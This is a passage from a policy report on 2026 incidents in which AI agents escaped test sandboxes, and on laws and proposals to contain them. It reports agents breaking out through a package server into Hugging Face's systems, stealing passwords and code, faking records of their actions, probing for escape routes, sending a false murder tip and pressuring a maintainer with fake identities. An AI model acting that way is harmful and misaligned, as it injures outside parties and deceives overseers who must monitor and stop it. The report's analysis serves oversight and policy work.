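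Anthropic has answered the concern about money more fully than the one about the joint business. It said that the work was too urgent to wait for a better way of funding it, and that pooled or government money should pay for evaluators in the long term. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) emphasised this tension between what Anthropic is doing and what it recommends. Anthropic also plans to use several evaluators with different sources of funding, and is discussing a trial in which METR would pay for its own work.

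Accenture still has an interest in Claude's success. Anthropic says Accenture's experience with business customers helps the evaluators understand how people use the models. That is a reasonable argument for hiring Accenture as an adviser, but a weaker one for relying on it as an independent judge. Additional evaluators would help more, if they could examine the same evidence and publish their disagreements.

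An evaluator can lack independence even if AI companies don't pay it. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, although METR takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. When METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 without payment, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final text. The assessment covered only whether the model could speed up AI research, not whether it would stay within its permitted scope.

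Anthropic will keep training and releasing models while the evaluators work, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. Embedded evaluators might discover a skipped containment check much sooner than outsiders would, but the announced arrangement doesn't let them block a release.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Some of the companies had made no comparable promise about evaluators before, including Nvidia, whose chief executive had just rejected a collective slowdown. The accord is voluntary and carries no legal penalty for companies that break it, so it only makes refusing an audit somewhat more embarrassing. It also does not settle what an auditor could see or do.

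### Cost, imitation and proof

| Commitment | What it cost | Whether rivals matched it | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing work | Days or weeks of delay | OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work after July; rivals launched models during OpenAI's September pause | Little beyond the companies' own announcements |
| Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra | Probably lost sales | Anthropic and Google kept launching models | That the model is not on sale, but not why |
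| Isolation and monitoring | Engineering work, research delays and about 20% extra computing power for monitored activity | Anthropic added live monitors and restricted some internet access | Some flaws, though METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs |
| Embedded evaluators | At least $1 billion from Anthropic over five years, if it spends what it expects to | OpenAI promised similar access | Not yet known, because there are no reporting standards |
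| White House accord | Little so far | Six companies signed | Who signed, but not yet who complies |

OpenAI's decision to hold back a planned product is the strongest evidence that a company will accept a commercial loss for safety, but no rival matched it and OpenAI can reverse it. Rivals were quicker to copy the promise of evaluators, which doesn't oblige anyone to delay a model. The September pause shows why verification matters for more demanding commitments. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October but did not disclose this until 23 October, so a competitor that had agreed to pause for as long as OpenAI did could have waited three weeks too long.

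## Which laws and proposals would make dangerous tests safer?

Suppose a model that only a company's own staff can use breaks into another firm's systems during a test. It steals passwords and private code, but nobody gets hurt and the financial damage is small. OpenAI's agents did roughly this to Hugging Face in July 2026. Under the laws that California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed, the company could probably decide for itself what to tell the authorities, just as it could if it were bound only by voluntary promises.

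### Why state laws would miss the break-in

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and puts extra duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a large enough model, so unreleased models count too.

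The break-in escapes the law because of how SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report within 15 days of discovering it. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text, which lists four kinds:

- Somebody gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.
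- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

Without deaths, injuries or enormous damage, only the rule on deception could apply. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) thought the Hugging Face attack arguably met part of that rule, because the agents may have deceived OpenAI in a test designed to measure hacking, not deception. But they doubted that an attack with no injuries and limited financial harm showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The outside investigators later found that agents had faked some of their recorded actions, which is further evidence of deception but not of catastrophic risk.

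California officials also concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. This description overstates the exclusion, which covers only tests designed to elicit deception.

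SB 53 imposes some duties on large developers for models they use internally. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state a confidential summary of their assessments of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. A company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is probably less than OpenAI spent on computing power alone to investigate the July attack. Only the state's attorney general can sue.

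New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. They shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours, but Arnold and Llerena point out that both laws define a critical safety incident exactly as California does. Both allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* and Latham & Watkins.

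Two features of New York's law could matter for tests. A developer must report an incident once it reasonably believes one has occurred, so it can't wait until it is certain. The law also creates an office, funded by fees on developers, that can issue rules, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with its law.

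### The EU's gap for internal models

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay and to secure the models and their infrastructure. The Next Web interprets those duties as beginning only when a developer places a model on the market. OpenAI never did so with the research model that caused most of the damage at Hugging Face.

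The attack also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model. If Sol was already on the EU market, OpenAI may have had to report the model's part in the attack. But the European Commission could not yet enforce the rules. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules applied to new models from August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

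The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives companies one way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to take account of near misses and to assess risks throughout a model's development, with lighter tests at set points, such as when training reaches a certain amount of computing power. However, the code requires a full risk assessment only before a model goes on the market and in certain later circumstances.

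It requires much more detailed incident reports than California does, where a report needs little more than the date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a signatory must include details such as the chain of events, the root cause and the corrective action. The first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and the final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident.

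| Law | When it applies | Must the company report the break-in? | Duties for models used only internally |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Probably not | Risk framework and regular confidential summaries |
| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Probably not | Incident reports must state whether internal use was involved |
| Illinois SB 315 | From 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Probably not | Risk framework, regular summaries and a yearly outside audit |
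| EU AI Act and code of practice | Since 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Probably not, if the model was never on the market | Companies that follow the code assess risks during development |

### Federal testing and investigations

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. A 2026 executive order set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models and let the director of the National Security Agency decide which models it covers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Agencies had until 1 August to create a classified process for measuring those models' cyber abilities. On 8 July 2026, The Next Web's *AI’s hacking skills are outgrowing the tests built to measure them* cited a Financial Times report that the standards could arrive that week.

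Morris noted that, after the July attack, the government was also considering a voluntary programme to assess powerful models' cyber risks 30 days before release. Neither plan would have stopped the attack. A company might never submit a model that it doesn't intend to release, and a benchmark of a model's abilities doesn't measure whether the company running the test can contain it.

A Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Axios also reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened a separate inquiry into OpenAI over the breach in September. Investigators in either inquiry might obtain the test schedules and internal messages that outsiders lack. Mission Local reported in September that members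 of Congress had asked OpenAI for key records with little success.

Representative Greg Casar wants mandatory independent testing and disclosure of security incidents, according to Fortune (2026). Representative Ro Khanna has proposed an institute to regulate reinforcement learning, which he blames for the OpenAI attack. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told the Guardian that he wants a national law that sets mandatory safety standards and includes a way to pause development. He expects an opportunity in early 2027, when a new Congress begins.

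### California's plan

California has the most detailed proposals. Governor Gavin Newsom requested them in September, two years after he vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Mission Local that it would have covered the Hugging Face attack. That is plausible, but requiring audits wouldn't necessarily have prevented the attack.

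Newsom released the recommendations on 18 November. Under them, the state would set minimum safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The same week, state Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, CalMatters reported in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

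The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

One argument for legislating slowly is that premature rules can lock in ineffective policies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, makes this argument but also warns that late rules leave the public exposed. It sees SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later laws. But SB 53 can't do this well if its reporting rules don't cover incidents like the July attack. The report recommends that California make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents.

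### Containment that rises with capability

A containment standard could specify how strongly a company must isolate a model, based on the model's ability. This would address cases where staff underestimate a model and rely on a sandbox that held weaker ones. OpenAI has asked California to require stronger cybersecurity throughout development, and the state's recommendations would require companies to write containment plans and have someone else verify them. SB 53's current cybersecurity provision is instead meant to stop people from stealing or altering a model's weights.

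A model that could find zero-days might have to run without any connection to shared servers. The strictest form of this isolation is an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the outside world. Experts cited by Morris recommend air-gapping and strict separation from the company's working systems.

Stronger isolation makes tests less realistic, and it also takes money and time. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI said its own improvements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

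The main objection is that perhaps no sandbox is secure enough. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that it is hard to build one "secure against a thing that is much smarter than you". Sandboxes may eventually fail for that reason, but OpenAI's agents got out through an ordinary package server, which OpenAI could have replaced with a read-only folder.

Another problem with a standard based on capability is that a company has to test a model before it knows how much containment the model needs. The company could solve this by assuming that each new model is considerably more capable than the last until tests show otherwise.

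### Monitoring with a rule for stopping

OpenAI also wants California to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that developers would watch for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That description fits the Hugging Face attack well, but it would not clearly cover the false murder tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police, or an agent that used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer.

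On 27 June, OpenAI staff saw the alert and let the run continue, so monitoring alone would not have fixed the failure. A law could also require a company to write down, before a test begins, which events will stop the test and who may restart it. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for alerts is an example.

Such a rule requires computing power for the monitors, and companies lose work whenever a false alarm interrupts a run. Staff might respond by making the monitors less sensitive. Regulators could discourage this by staging escapes and checking whether the monitors detect them.

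California's proposed shutdown power would apply much later. Officials could halt a model immediately if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The developer could challenge the order in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed.

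This power would not have stopped the July attack, because OpenAI did not learn of the attack until it was mostly over. A related recommendation is that developers show they can shut down their models. That might have helped more, since OpenAI was still building a tool to stop every run of a test at once.

### Testing during training

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and some other evaluators want outside tests to start during training, and California's recommendations would make this mandatory. Testers could check copies of a model saved at different stages for habits such as trying to break out when a task proves impossible. Repeated tests might have revealed before July that this habit was growing in one of OpenAI's training runs.

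Evaluators would need access to unfinished, secret models, and every extra round of tests takes computing power. More hacking tests would also create more chances for an agent to escape. But testers could find out how a model reacts to an impossible task without involving hacking, for example by asking it to fill in a spreadsheet from documents it can't open, as OpenAI unintentionally did in May.

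Outside testers also depend on the companies' goodwill, as Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing. To reduce that dependence, the state's recommendations would have California license auditors and revoke the licences of those that lack independence or expertise. California might also assign auditors to companies, which would give auditors much less reason to please their clients. But the state would need enough expertise to judge the auditors, and Ziosi and colleagues say it still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluating models.

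### Reporting near misses

Newsom's September order asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The November recommendations would widen the rules and cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours.

A shorter deadline would help only if companies also had to report near misses. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day, so a 48-hour deadline for reporting the attack would have changed nothing. But OpenAI staff had known since 27 June that agents were misusing the package server. If OpenAI had been required to report that misuse within 48 hours, it would have had to do so by 29 June. A 15-day deadline would have let it wait until 12 July, the day after the agents got into Hugging Face's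 servers.

Arnold and Llerena propose requiring companies to report anything likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, including unexpected behaviour, advanced cyber abilities and security failures. They would also let officials demand more information after an incident. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, would go further and make companies publish records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents did. These records would give outsiders much better evidence, but could also contain private data or usable attack methods.

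Reporting costs little compared with air-gapped networks, but it can discourage companies from looking for problems. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies submit some reports in anonymous, combined form, and setting a minimum standard for risk assessments so that no company gains by skipping them. If paperwork might slow an emergency response, a short notice would be enough at first.

Reports also have to reach people who can act on them. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and Arnold and Llerena criticize some state laws for restricting officials from passing on what they learn about internal models. They want officials to share that information with federal agencies and warn vulnerable companies where appropriate. A report in June would not have helped Hugging Face unless someone had warned the company.

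### Contracts that let customers recheck old tests

A customer can ask for better records without waiting for a new law. A column in SC Media proposes three terms for contracts with outside testing firms:

- The tester keeps a dated record of each run, including the version of the test environment, the network settings, the permitted targets and the model's safeguards.
- If the tester finds a serious fault in an environment, it tells every customer whose tests used that environment, even if the fault came to light in somebody else's test.
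- Customers can ask which of their past runs the fault affected.

These terms address the contractor's error behind the break-ins at Anthropic. Irregular said its customers' public disclosures all traced to the same problem in one evaluation scenario. One of those disclosures came from OpenAI, whose model attacked a real website because it had the same name as the fictional target. Under the proposed terms, the first discovery of the open connection would have triggered checks for every affected customer.

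The tester would have to store more data and admit its faults to more customers. It might also object that every small bug would count as an incident, so the column limits the duty to serious faults in systems that a customer's tests used. The terms can't prevent the first break-in, because the tester can't notify customers of a fault until somebody finds it.

### Simulated and government-run ranges

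A fully simulated range contains everything an agent needs, including websites, software packages and imaginary users, so the agent has no reason to use the real internet. Such a range would have prevented the harm in the UK AI Security Institute's test, where agents had internet access to download tools. Morris says the institute is reviewing its approach to real-world access.

A convincing copy of the internet is expensive to build and maintain, and it is still incomplete. David Slater of Armadin said that testers are already "very far away" from measuring whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment. An agent may also behave differently if it realises that its surroundings are fake. These problems are good reasons to interpret the results cautiously, but they don't justify exposing strangers to an attack. Testers could copy only the services a task needs and accept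 that they won't be able to measure some abilities.

A government could run such ranges for every developer, so that companies wouldn't control the tests or the scores. The classified federal process might develop in that direction. But public ownership doesn't guarantee containment, as the UK institute's failure showed.

### Proposals to slow the race

All of these measures would leave companies free to compete as hard as before. In July 2026, about two months before Amodei's similarly titled essay, 1,134 people in the AI industry signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asked Washington for a way to slow the race. One signatory, a Google DeepMind employee, told Business Insider that government intervention was still needed after OpenAI's August pause because only the leading companies are in a position to slow down. The employee doubted that xAI would ever do so voluntarily.

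The letter is good evidence that many people in the industry want outside help to slow down, but much weaker evidence that a government could design a slowdown that works. A binding pause would address a company's fear that it will fall behind if it stops alone, but officials would have to check whether every company had stopped, including in its internal research.

**Minimum testing periods.** A law could give outside evaluators a fixed time with each model before release, which would stop companies from cutting the period to a few days. The proposed federal assessment would do this if it became mandatory and lasted the full 30 days. A company could prepare its next model in the meantime, so it would lose less than a month of development. But a fixed period would not cover internal models, and companies could still rush their own tests. Arnold and Llerena favour reports on a set schedule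 because these reduce the incentive to rush an assessment before a launch. They credit the idea to evaluation organisations such as METR.

**Limits on publishing attack scores.** If companies could not advertise how well their models attack, they would gain less from winning a benchmark. In some theoretical models of AI races, closely matched companies are also more careful when their capabilities are hidden. But defenders use the scores to choose products and prepare for new attacks, and outside researchers use them to check companies' claims. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, including the results, when they release a new model, although they may remove details that would endanger security. A narrower rule could allow companies to publish those results but ban them from comparing themselves with named rivals in advertising. It would do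 little to stop them from competing privately for customers who can ask for the scores.

Competition law can treat an agreement between rivals to delay products as illegal collusion. An exemption could let companies share information about escapes, agree on containment standards or pause together. The EU code already encourages companies to share evaluation methods and infrastructure, as long as they comply with EU law. Sharing safety information is fairly easy to defend, but an agreement on release dates could also keep prices high or shut out a new competitor. A regulator could reduce that risk by approving each agreement in advance and setting an end date.

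### Who would gain from stricter rules?

Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which specialises in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's proposals for California could create a regulatory "moat", because established companies could pay for more safety staff and monitoring while new ones might struggle to. OpenAI made the same point about compliance costs when it opposed state rules in 2025, writing that "large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot". Kimura added that the new protections might still be necessary.

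Legislators can protect small companies by exempting them, and the $500 million revenue threshold already exempts them from many duties. The computing threshold will exempt fewer developers over time. Only a handful of models exceed it now, but Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Exemptions also leave a risk, because a small company's agent can break into a hospital's computers as easily as a large company's can.

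Strict rules could also give an advantage to developers who ignore them. Lehane warned that freely downloadable models, many of them Chinese, are only months behind the leading models, and said that defenders will need better models to resist them. State laws formally apply to any developer whose models people in the state can use, but no state can recall a model that users around the world have already downloaded. The risk of helping rule-breaking developers is a serious objection to a long pause by American companies alone. It is a much weaker objection to isolating dangerous tests or reporting escapes, which slow a company only a little.

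Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who now leads a verification institute, criticised companies that oppose regulation and blame their rivals for the pace of development. "You can't complain about an irresponsible AI race while fighting commonsense guardrails," he wrote in the Guardian. He noted that some of the companies now asking for rules had been trying less than a year earlier to overturn most state AI laws.

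The table gives the cause each proposal addresses and the failure of 2026 it might have prevented.

| Proposal | Cause it addresses | Failure it might have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Containment that rises with capability | Underestimated capability | The escape of OpenAI's agents, if the standard had banned shared servers |
| Monitoring with a stopping rule | Ordinary management failure | OpenAI's decision to continue after the 27 June alert |
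| Testing during training | Training that rewarded rule-breaking | Possibly the OpenAI agents' habit of probing for ways out |
| Reports of near misses | Ordinary management failure | Possibly the Hugging Face attack, if officials had acted on a report in May or June |
| Contract terms for rechecking tests | Contractor's error | Repeat break-ins through the same fault, once somebody had found it |
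| Fully simulated ranges | Unnecessary internet access | The UK institute's attacks on real people |
| State shutdown power | A company's refusal to stop | None: OpenAI did not know about the attack in time |
| Minimum testing periods | Rushed outside testing | None of the known break-ins |
| Limits on publishing scores | Competition for the highest score | None that the evidence can show |
| Coordination or a binding pause | Fear of falling behind | Possibly some of OpenAI's haste, if a rival caused it |
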